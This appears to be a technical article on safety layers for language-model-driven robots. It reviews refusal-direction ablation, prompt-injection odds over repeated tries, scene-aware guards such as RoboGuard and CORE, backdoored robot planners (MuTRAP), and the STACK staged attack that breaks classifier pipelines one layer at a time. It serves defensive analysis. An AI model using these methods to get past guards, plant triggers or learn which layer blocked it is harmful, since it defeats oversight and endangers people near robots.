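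Later work complicates this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction leaves the other with 87% of its length. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried the subtraction on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and reversed at most 4% of refusals while keeping the output coherent. Subtracting another direction removed 88% of refusals, but only by reducing the output to nonsense. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama models and less so in Gemma.

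So the single switch describes some models better than others. Its absence in GPT-OSS rules out one low-effort attack but doesn't show that the model resists others. Neither explanation accounts for most of the prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A model has little reason to refuse a request to send an email as part of an office procedure, so the attacker has no refusal to suppress.

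*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined questions about hazardous knowledge, asked either openly or as multiple choice. Removing the refusal direction made open-ended refusals less likely but hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, so the mechanism seems to play little part when the answer has to be a letter. This may bear on robots, because a joint angle is a similarly narrow format. The experiment involved no robots, so the comparison is only an analogy, but it fits the drop that Sun and colleagues measured when models produced movements instead of text.

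### A thousand tries

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 tries, and a 99.3% chance after 1,000. To hold that chance to 1% over 1,000 tries, the success rate per try would have to be about one in 100,000.

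Contestants beat every challenge in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, even though in two of the challenges only 0.2% to 0.9% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, depending on the settings and the defence.

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their success rate as they go. But some targets may be immune to everything a particular attacker knows. If half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 1% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.5% per attempt, but the chance of success after 1,000 attempts is only 50%. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.8 show a mild form of this second effect. A 0.5% success rate on one attempt would imply 7.2% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 5.5%.

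Attackers can reuse instructions that work, which increases the risk for a company with many robots. Liu and colleagues took instructions that had worked in at least one simulated starting position and tested them in 20. Of those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.5% remained effective. An attacker can buy one robot, spend a month finding instructions that work on it, and then use them on other people's robots from outside their windows.

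Defenders of the model layer have a good partial answer, since a company can close an attacker's account. Suppose it does so after 20 failed attempts. At a 0.5% success rate per try, each account gives the attacker a 9.5% chance of succeeding, and 1,000 tries require 50 accounts. That would stop most hobbyists. However, the company has to recognise the failed attempts, and closing accounts works only against jailbreaks by the account holder. In a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim, and the stranger outside the kitchen has no account to close. The company may also be unable to monitor a model that runs on the robot's own computer.

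Another fair objection is that these results don't show how much effort an attack takes, which matters a great deal in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they say they were not measuring how hard it was. The search attack needed a median of 13 queries to succeed against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, on which it failed in a quarter of scenarios. The medians leave out the failures, so the true difference is larger. Still, a person could make 58 queries in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster. The researchers expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

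The models in that study date from 2025. Anthropic's recent system cards indicate that newer ones resist better in text and on screens, so it would be wrong to apply MetaSecAlign's 96% to a current Claude model. But the newer tests also cap the number of attempts. The robot trials by Sun and colleagues included several models released in September 2026, and better refusals in text did not prevent the drop.

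### Where a refusal is worth having

Refusals reliably turn away many plainly harmful requests when the input is of a kind the developer tested and the person gives up after a few attempts. This covers much everyday misuse. Refusals can also slow a determined attacker. Developers can measure that delay and should publish it as a number of queries or hours instead of a single percentage.

Refusals are also useful as an alarm. An attacker who succeeds once in 200 tries fails 199 times for each success, on average. If the robot's software counts refusals and locks the shopping account after the fifth, the attacker has about a 2.5% chance of succeeding before the lock. The owner will sometimes trigger the lock by accident but can unlock the account from a phone in a few seconds. Counting refusals helps only when the model notices the attack and declines, so it does little against an injection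 disguised as a routine chore.

For movement, the firm with the kitchen robot should not rely on its supplier's refusals until it has tested them on its own arm. Sun and colleagues found that the same models refused 19% of tasks while moving the gripper but 84% when they had to write a plan first. The robot could therefore give the model each task in writing, with a list of the objects in view, and start the arm only if the model agrees. Nobody has shown that this works against an attacker who prepares for both steps, and a wrong object list would spoil the check.

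None of this is enough to carry the safety burden for the pan of hot oil. "Carry the pan into the hall" is an ordinary instruction, like "put the can on the burner". On the real robot, the models with gripper control refused the burner and power-bank tasks only 8 times in 254.

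## Can a safety check judge an action without understanding the scene?

Suppose a robot is pouring boiling water from a kettle. As Barez points out, the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A force limit would allow both, because a stream of 100 ml a second falling 10 cm pushes on whatever it hits with about 0.14 newtons, a thousandth of the 140-newton limit in the earlier collision example. A speed limit doesn't help either, because careful pouring is slow.

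An engineer could write a rule that forbids pouring when the liquid is above 45 °C and a hand is within 30 cm of the stream. A few lines of code can enforce it, and they are easy to verify. But something still has to detect the hand, and the rule doesn't cover other hazards, such as bleach in a coffee cup, unless someone thinks of them before an accident. A model that understands kitchens might recognise both hazards without a rule for either, but then the check is itself a trained network, with mistakes nobody can list in advance and inputs an attacker can manipulate.

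### The same movement, safe and unsafe

*HazardArena* tests this problem by pairing each unsafe task with safe "twins" that have the same layout and need much the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the unsafe one. The benchmark has 51 risky scenarios in seven categories, and the main experiments used ten sets of twins.

A check that sees only the movement can't separate the twins. If the movements are the same in both cases, then

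$$P(\text{block}\mid\text{unsafe})=P(\text{block}\mid\text{safe})$$

so a limit strict enough to stop 90% of the unsafe tasks would also stop 90% of the safe ones.

Robot models that could see the scene and read the instruction did little better. The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on safe demonstrations only. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at unsafe versions of those tasks that they had never practised. For the robot model π0, the success rate at putting something harmful into a drink rose from 0% early in training to 34% at the end. On average, the finished model completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones.

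A robot may fail to complete an unsafe task because it is clumsy, not because it is cautious, so *HazardArena* also records whether it reaches the point where harm is imminent, such as holding a fork up to a socket. π0 reached that point in 61% of unsafe trials, nearly twice as often as it completed the task. When the task was to push an object into a power outlet, a model called NORA completed it slightly less often than one called VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached the critical point more often (62% against 46%). A test that counted only completed accidents would have ranked NORA as safer.

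The researchers then added a vision-language model as an outside judge. It receives the instruction, a camera image and a short label for the intended action, and answers "allow" or "refuse".

| Hazard | Unsafe tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
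| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge did well on familiar dangers but never flagged throwing away valuables as unsafe. It also relied heavily on text. With the image alone, it caught 24% of unsafe tasks. With the text alone, it caught 92% but blocked 25% of safe tasks, compared with 14% when it had both, so the image mainly reduced false alarms. This reliance on text is worrying in the kettle example, where the owner says "pour the tea" without mentioning a hazard and only the image shows the child's hand.

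The judge took about three seconds per answer, so the system queried it at the start of a task and again about every 20 control steps. When the judge refuses, the robot holds still and may open its gripper. Neither safely interrupts a pour, since a tilted kettle keeps pouring and opening the gripper drops it. *HazardArena* therefore applies the refusal mainly before the critical point, so the judge has to predict the harm.

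### A logic check for two rooms

RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to interpret the scene and write rules for it, then uses ordinary logic software to check the robot's plan against those rules. The language model receives the builder's general safety rules, a list of the robot's commands and the current world model. It does not receive the user's request, so presenting a harmful request as part of a film script can fool the planner, but that story never reaches the guard.

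RoboGuard's world model is a graph of the places the robot can drive to, the paths between them and the objects at each place. Take a home with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall, and a robot whose only command is "goto". The world model shows a toddler in the hall and hot oil on the robot's tray. The builder's general rule is to harm no one. The language model reasons in writing that the oil could burn the toddler, then produces the constraint

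$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto(hall)}$$

This is linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never go to the hall.

Software converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with fixed moves between them. This one needs only two states, "fine" and "violated", and starts in "fine". The action goto(kitchen) leaves it there, but goto(hall) moves it permanently to "violated". The software runs the planner's actions through the automaton in order and checks the final state. A plan that stays in the kitchen ends in "fine", so the robot carries it out. A plan to visit the kitchen and then the hall ends in "violated", so RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the formula.

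The notation can also express order. To stop a robot from blocking a fire exit, the language model can write

$$G\,(\text{goto(exit)} \rightarrow F\,\neg\,\text{goto(exit)})$$

where $F$ means "eventually". The robot may drive to the exit but must later go somewhere else. A plan to visit the exit and then the kitchen passes, while a plan that ends at the exit fails. A filter that judged each command separately could not distinguish them, because both begin with the same move.

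Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a robot planner built on GPT-4o. The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person and finding a weapon, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. The strongest attacks used RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak from the earlier robot experiments.

| Attack | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
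|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to the guard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, shown the guard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the world model | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the guard's rules | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, shown all of these | Not applicable | 5.2% |

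On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 RoboPAIR attacks, though this is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%. The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard.

These results are strong, but each adaptive attack ran for only five rounds and used 15 model queries, while the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* could use 800. An attacker with more queries and access to the guard's internals would probably do better than 5.2%. The safe tasks were also easy, such as counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, so they are weak evidence of how often the guard would raise false alarms in a kitchen where the stove is on and a child is nearby.

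RoboGuard's success depends on how well its language model reasons. In one set of environments, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it wrote them directly. Adding randomness to the model's output had no effect when it reasoned first, but raised the rate to 25.7% when it didn't. The logic software was the same throughout, so the whole difference came from the quality of the constraints.

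### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated constraints, whatever the planner proposes, but their theorem does not cover whether those constraints are right. If the language model omits the constraint forbidding the hall, the automaton approves the trip with the hot oil, and the theorem still holds. The failures in their tests came from missing or inadequate constraints. For example, in some scenes the guard had to treat a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

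Longer instructions produce more of these mistakes. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), Taheri, Taban and colleagues tested instructions that mix legitimate chores with a harmful step. They found that RoboGuard's constraints could be incomplete or wrong. In one case, RoboGuard let a robot leave an oven on with the door open. SafePlan, another guard, refused the whole instruction, including a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

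RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and plans the rest. It drafts a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then merges the drafts, checking them again at each merge. On 97 long mixed instructions, no attack succeeded and the robot completed the legitimate part 83.5% of the time. However, RuleGraph writes its rules in plain language and has a language model judge whether a plan obeys them, so it has no counterpart to RoboGuard's theorem. It also reads the user's instruction and discards rules that would make a "legitimate" part impossible. An attacker who gets a harmful step labelled legitimate may therefore remove the rule against it too, although a later check of the overall goal might still catch the harm.

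Even perfect rules depend on the world model. The chance of stopping a hazard is roughly

$$P(\text{map right})\times P(\text{rules right}\mid\text{map right})\times P(\text{plan obeys rules})$$

RoboGuard's theorem sets the last term to 1. In the simulations, the guard received the map directly, so the tests mostly measured the middle term. About 2.5% of unsafe plans got through. If the robot's cameras also failed to put the toddler on the map 5% of the time, and RoboGuard missed the hazard each time, about 7.4% would get through. Better rules wouldn't stop most of those plans, because the toddler would be missing from the map.

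Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures. An attacker could compromise it by spoofing a sensor, but an incomplete map has the same effect. In one trial, the attacker told a physical robot to find a person and hit them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to write and let the robot explore. It forbade the robot from approaching the person only after the mapping software had added them to the map. The trial ended safely because the software recognised the person in time. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, accordingly recommends validating the world state that rule checks use, as well as running the checks themselves.

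### Rules from the camera image

CORE, the system presented in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), does not need a map made in advance. A vision-language model generates the safety rules from the camera image, combining each relevant object with one of four spatial terms. AROUND(wet floor sign) marks the area near the sign as dangerous, and BETWEEN(cones) closes the gaps in a line of traffic cones. ON(floor) marks a surface meant for travel, and NEAR(desk) marks an object the robot might hit.

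Other software finds those objects in the image and uses depth measurements to project the marked areas onto a grid of 20 cm squares. The estimated chance that a square is safe is the share of its readings that marked it safe:

$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

Squares below 0.5 are off limits, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

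Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with three alternatives in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 trials, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards a danger that obstacle avoidance would not prevent, such as an area closed off by cones.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous trips prevented, out of 30 | Harmless trips completed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
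| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 | 30 |
| A language model, before seeing the scene | 5 | 28 |
| CORE | 28 | 29 |
| The correct rules, supplied by the researchers | 29 | 30 |

CORE succeeded in 95% of trials overall, against 55% with rules written in advance and 50% with obstacle avoidance alone. All four versions used the same method to control the robot, so the differences in success rate directly measure how much understanding the scene adds. None of the failures came from the control software. On a real Boston Dynamics robot dog, CORE's success rate fell to 86.6%. It failed to prevent 2 of 15 dangerous trips and blocked 2 of 15 harmless ones.

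CORE's guarantee is much weaker than that of a barrier with a known distance. Ravichandran and colleagues calibrated how often the vision-language model detects a danger and calculated that at least 90% of trips would stay out of unsafe areas if the calibration is right. A robot that made 40 risky trips a day could average four failures daily without breaking that guarantee. In one simulated trial, the model listed a trash can and a table as obstacles but missed the wet floor sign.

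It is also slow. The system takes about 4.4 seconds to write the rules and another 0.75 to locate them in the scene. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels about 2.6 m in that time. The system also ignores measurements closer than 3 m because nearby objects block the camera's view of the wider scene. The robot would therefore need an ordinary collision check to protect a toddler who steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead.

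CORE takes its rules from images, so a stranger could try to influence them with a printed sign, the method UC Santa Cruz's CHAI attacks used against drones and cars. The CORE trials included misdirected robots but no hostile signs, so they don't show whether a notice reading "floor dry, safe to cross" would make CORE let a robot into a wet corridor.

### Harm spread over many steps

A check may also need to know what the robot did earlier. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, with unrelated chores in between. Serving coffee is an ordinary action, and a camera image of the cup might not reveal the bleach.

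A planner can produce such a plan even when the owner asks for nothing harmful. Many of the same Binghamton University researchers showed this in *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a particular word. The paper assumes that a robot company rents a large language model and adapts it to its robots by training a small set of extra parameters. An attacker who supplies the data for that training, or carries it out, can plant the backdoor without altering the large model.

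Across seven language models, each trigger produced the full harmful plan in 97% to 100% of tests. Without a trigger, the planners gave normal plans at least 99.4% of the time and did household tasks in simulation about as well as clean planners. Even with 20 triggers in one planner, the least reliable trigger worked 98.1% of the time. The researchers also had a real robot arm carry out a harmful plan, using a toy knife and a toy hand. A five-person firm that bought an adapted planner from a contractor could run thousands of ordinary tests and find nothing wrong. Screening the owner's requests wouldn't help much, since a triggered request is a normal chore with one odd word in it, so the firm needs something that checks the plan.

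PROTEA, a checker of this kind, first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the scene description. A language model then judges one action at a time, using the current state of the remaining objects and a list of earlier actions. If the model approves the action, it predicts how the objects will change and stores the result for the next step. If a cup contains bleach, for example, the stored state should show this when the robot picks up the cup to serve coffee.

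Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on household plans to which they had added harmful steps, sometimes separated by five or more harmless ones. They compared it with having the same model read the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were real, whole plan | Alarms that were real, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
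| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, judging each step closely produced more false alarms and caught almost no additional harm. They flagged the robot for walking towards a trash can or throwing away clean towels. In a home, where nearly every plan is harmless, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. PROTEA did help weaker judges such as Phi-4, which caught only 51% of harmful plans when it read them whole and substantially more with PROTEA. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may need less help with long plans. *PlanGuard* (2026) proposes another detector that examines the complete plan before the robot starts.

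Every judge had the most trouble with the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone thrown in the trash. The judge in *HazardArena* also missed every hazard to property. Nothing burns or breaks when a robot drops a box in the bin, so the judge has to know that the box contains the owner's medicine. It could learn this from the owner, but not from better knowledge of household dangers.

### How much understanding to pay for

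People can sometimes supply the context a safety check needs before the robot starts. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) considers a hospital robot taking medicine to Station 101. A printed notice says that the station is closed and sends the robot to Station 103. A check for physical safety alone could approve the new route, because it is physically safe. In the paper's design, the operator digitally signs a mission that names the package, the destination and the permitted areas, and ordinary code rejects any action outside it. Text from the camera can't change the signed fields. In 240 preliminary trials, two language models followed an injected change of mission 109 times, and the code rejected all 109 resulting actions.

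This check doesn't need to judge whether the notice is plausible, but the robot still has to know which station it has reached. The check also works only for missions that somebody can specify narrowly. A signed order to make tea wouldn't protect a child who reaches for the mug, so Chepuri and Srivastava pair their check with a separate one for physical safety.

For the kettle, a check must detect that the water is hot and that a hand is in the way. It doesn't need the owner's request, and there is good reason to withhold it, as RoboGuard does. The firm should also let such a check add restrictions but never remove the fixed limits on speed, force and distance. If someone fools the check, the robot loses the extra protection but keeps those limits. An attacker could still make the robot stop unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful unless the robot is in the middle of pouring.

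To trust a check that understands the scene, the firm has to rely on test results, which may change with the model, the camera or the home. RuleGraph stopped every attack in its 97 long instructions, and RoboGuard stopped all 35 on the real robot, but samples that small can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent. In simulation, RoboGuard let through 2% to 5% of the RoboPAIR attacks, and CORE failed to prevent 2 of 30 dangerous trips even though nobody was attacking it. Such checks reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile for a robot that might throw away the wrong box, but they fail too often to be the only protection against scalding a child.

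The alternative is to simplify the scene. The firm could let the robot pour hot water only at a fixed tray, with a switch that a mug presses down and a curtain of infrared beams around the tray. If anything crosses the beams, the robot tips the kettle upright. The beams don't need to distinguish a toddler's hand from a tea towel, and an engineer can test the setup in a day. But the robot then can't refill a cup at the dinner table.

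## Do the layers fail independently?

Suppose the kitchen robot has two safeguards against carrying hot oil past the toddler, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. This multiplication makes layering look very powerful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that several independent safety techniques, each failing 1% of the time, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. Reaching that figure takes five techniques.

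But if both safeguards use the same camera and the kitchen is dark, they will probably miss the toddler together. Let $p$ be the miss rate of each safeguard and $b$ the share of its misses that come from a cause common to both. Then

$$P(\text{both miss})\approx pb+\big(p(1-b)\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 10%, the joint miss rate is 1.8% when $b$ is 0.1 and 5.3% when $b$ is 0.5. In the second case, adding a safeguard only about halves the misses, whereas an independent safeguard would cut them by 90%.

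Adding layers doesn't solve the problem if the common cause defeats them all. With five techniques that each fail 1% of the time and a $b$ of 0.1, the common cause alone makes all five fail together once in a thousand times, which is ten million times as often as if they failed independently.

### The factor engineers use for hardware

Safety engineers call $b$ the beta factor, $\beta$. The beta-factor model splits a part's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent portion, $(1-\beta)\lambda$, and a common-cause portion, $\beta\lambda$. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries.

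Suppose the robot has two relays, either of which can cut power to the arm. Each develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours, and someone tests both once a year. If $\tau$ is the time between tests, the average chance that neither relay works when the robot needs to stop is

$$\frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

A single relay would be out of order about one time in 230. Two relays would both be out of order one time in 39,000 if they failed independently, but one time in 4,100 if 5% of each relay's faults had a common cause (a beta factor of 5%). Common causes would then account for nine tenths of the joint failures. Adding a third relay would reduce the chance of all the relays failing independently, but not the chance of a common-cause failure.

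Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. If steam from the stove corrodes both relays, the steam is the root cause and their shared housing is the coupling factor. The firm can seal the housing or move one relay. Other coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff and procedures.

IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating beta. It gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make the decision, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as relays. These figures are rough, since Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained.

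They are also a poor guide to software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same input. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the factor to software in digital control systems. For AI safeguards, a designer can measure the overlap in their failures directly.

### How often AI safeguards miss the same cases

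Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges on 560 harmful actions that a software agent might propose. The table shows two pairs of these layers. Its last column converts each pair's joint miss rate $P$ into an equivalent number of independent layers, $\ln P/\ln g$, where $g$ is the geometric mean of the two layers' individual miss rates.

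| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

The result for the two judges implies a $b$ of about 0.46, well above the 10% that the IEC checklist allows for sensors. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from a single vendor. This may be partly because some cases are hard for any judge. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to case difficulty, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't determine the share.

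The rules do well on independence, but an independent safeguard can still be of little use. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set of cloud-computing cases they did not target. Adding rules for that field lowered their overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. The study's formal test of independence was also inconclusive, even for the rules.

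The figures also depend on what happens when a judge refers an action for human review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Most of them would be misses if the owner approved every prompt on the phone.

Nobody in Yang's study was trying to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attackers, against seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old model. They point out that "failing together" can mean that attackers can reach the same harmful goals past each safeguard using separate attacks, that one input gets past both safeguards, or that an attack on the whole assembled system succeeds. The multiplication argument concerns a single input,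 for which

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, every 0.1 of correlation adds 0.9 percentage points to the joint rate.

When the attacker prepared separately for each safeguard, the same harmful goals tended to succeed against different safeguards. Much of this overlap came from some goals being easier to reach than others. Two runs of the attack on the undefended model also tended to succeed on the same goals, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation.

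Most of the seven safeguards had too little effect for their effects to overlap much. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without a defence, 3% with a guard classifier and 65% with a second safeguard. The other five made no clear difference. A filter for improbable text, for example, blocked every prompt that ended in an optimised string of characters but none of the hundred fluent ones. Under a different attack, the guard classifier let through 19%.

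Measuring the layers separately also made the assembled system look better than it was. In every comparison precise enough to be informative, more attacks got through than expected from the separate results. The false alarm rate was 83%, compared with a predicted 60%.

### Breaking a pipeline one part at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline from an input classifier, the open model Qwen3-14B and an output classifier. Each classifier was a Gemma 2 model prompted with instructions and a few examples. They tested the pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests about weapons.

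A standard attack that rephrases requests using persuasion techniques succeeded on 99% of requests against the undefended model and on none against the full pipeline. The conditions favoured the defender, because McKenzie and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless queries. At that rate, a household making 40 harmless requests a day would have six refused.

Their staged attack, STACK, first uses the persuasion method on the model, then searches for text that makes the input classifier accept the request, and finally searches for text that makes the output classifier accept the answer. It succeeded on 71% of the requests. The added text sometimes distracted the model and made its answers less useful, which partly explains why the figure stayed below 99%. Training the attack took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, not counting failed experiments.

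The attacker in that test could see which part had blocked each attempt. Suppose three layers each let through 1% of attempts, independently. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed must get past all three at once, which takes a million tries on average:

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\times\frac{1}{0.01}\times\frac{1}{0.01}=1{,}000{,}000$$

If the system reveals which layer stopped the attempt, the attacker can spend about 100 tries getting past the input classifier, keep the text that worked, and move on to the model and then the output classifier:

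$$\frac{1}{0.01}+\frac{1}{0.01}+\frac{1}{0.01}=300$$

This assumes that text that gets past one layer will still get past it when the attacker adds text for the others. If the company closes an account after 20 failed attempts, the staged attacker needs about 15 accounts and the other attacker about 50,000. The layers' misses are independent in both calculations, so independence doesn't guarantee that the numbers of attempts needed to beat each layer will multiply.

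Hiding which layer blocked a request helps but isn't a complete defence. In another test, the team developed text to get past the classifiers on a substitute pipeline built from different models, then used it on the original target. The attack succeeded on 33% of the requests, with about $30 of computing and 40 attempts per request on the target. It still needed some access, because the team chose the best pieces of text by testing them on the target's separate parts. They argue that an attacker could instead test combinations on the whole pipeline.

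The same approach worked on commercial systems of the time. With one template, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons. The team also found a jailbreak for GPT-5, whose input classifiers did not flag text inside images. Anthropic and OpenAI have since fixed some of these weaknesses.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever stage produced it. They also recommend running each query through all the stages, even after one has flagged it, because a quick refusal reveals that an early stage flagged the query. To make substitute classifiers less useful to attackers, developers should keep their own classifiers and closely related models private, and train them on data that outsiders don't have. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the team's shorter account, adds that developers should test the assembled system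 against attacks designed for several layers.

These remedies are harder to apply to a robot because its behavior shows which layer intervened. A spoken apology indicates the model, a message about the spending limit indicates the tool permissions, and an arm that slows down indicates the controller. The owner needs most of this information, and an attacker can buy the same robot and study it at home. The firm can partly address the problem with layers that ignore wording, such as the spending cap, because knowing that the cap blocked an order doesn't help the attacker bypass it.

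### One camera, one base model, one network

Multimodal systems often have several checks that depend on one component. The same camera may feed both the planner and the guard. RoboGuard, for example, relies on the same map as the planner it checks. Suppose the camera misses a toddler 2% of the time, and the planner and the guard each overlook 3% of the toddlers it does capture. If those oversights are independent, about 2.1% of toddlers get past both checks, nearly all because of the camera. A guard ten times as good would lower this only to 2.0%. Adding a floor sensor that misses one toddler in ten, for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.2%.

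If the planner and the guard come from the same base model, wording or an image that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. A guard that reads the main model's internal state, like the stage of Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers that uses the least compute, shares that model's network. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a simple detector of this kind blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the fluent attack prompts, because the attack had moved the detector's score into the harmless range. Their detector was much simpler than Anthropic's, so the result shows a risk but doesn't predict how well Anthropic's would work.

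Below the models, robots use middleware, software that carries messages between their programs. A false message can reach the motors without passing through any model. Feng and colleagues include this among three chains of failure, which they offer as illustrations, not a complete classification. The last column of the table lists a safeguard outside each chain.

| Starting point | How the failure spreads | Safeguard that could still work |
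|---|---|---|
| Spoofed sensor | A laser pulse creates a false object, the planner reacts to it, and the robot brakes suddenly | A second kind of sensor that does not detect the object |
| Compromised middleware | An intruder's program joins the network without authentication and sends a false speed command, and the motor exceeds its safe range | A speed limit inside the motor drive |
| Poisoned data | A tampered recording enters the training set and plants a hidden behaviour in the model, which a particular scene later triggers | A fixed limit on force or reach |

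In the spoofed-sensor chain, the safety response causes the harm. A robot that brakes suddenly for a false object may spill the oil it is carrying. More checks that use the same lidar would only increase its confidence that it should stop.

The middleware chain bypasses every check on the owner's words, the model's reasoning and the plan, and can also bypass a control barrier. The limit in the motor drive still holds as long as nobody can change it over the same network.

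Data poisoning can affect both the guard and the planner if the firm trains them on the same recordings. Feng and colleagues note that the hidden behaviour can also arrive through a compromised update channel. If one update server can replace the model, the guard, the spending rules and the speed limit, it is a single point of failure, because compromising it is enough to defeat the whole protection. A speed limit that requires a physical key to change would remain in force if the server were compromised.

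### The tests that were not sealed off

Four incidents at Anthropic show how one mistake can weaken two layers at once. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July. In these exercises, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online.

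Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The remaining safeguards were the sealed environment and the model's own judgement. But the environment was not sealed, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. The same misunderstanding led Anthropic to give the models false information about their surroundings, which impaired their judgement in the cases where it had to make up for the missing seal.

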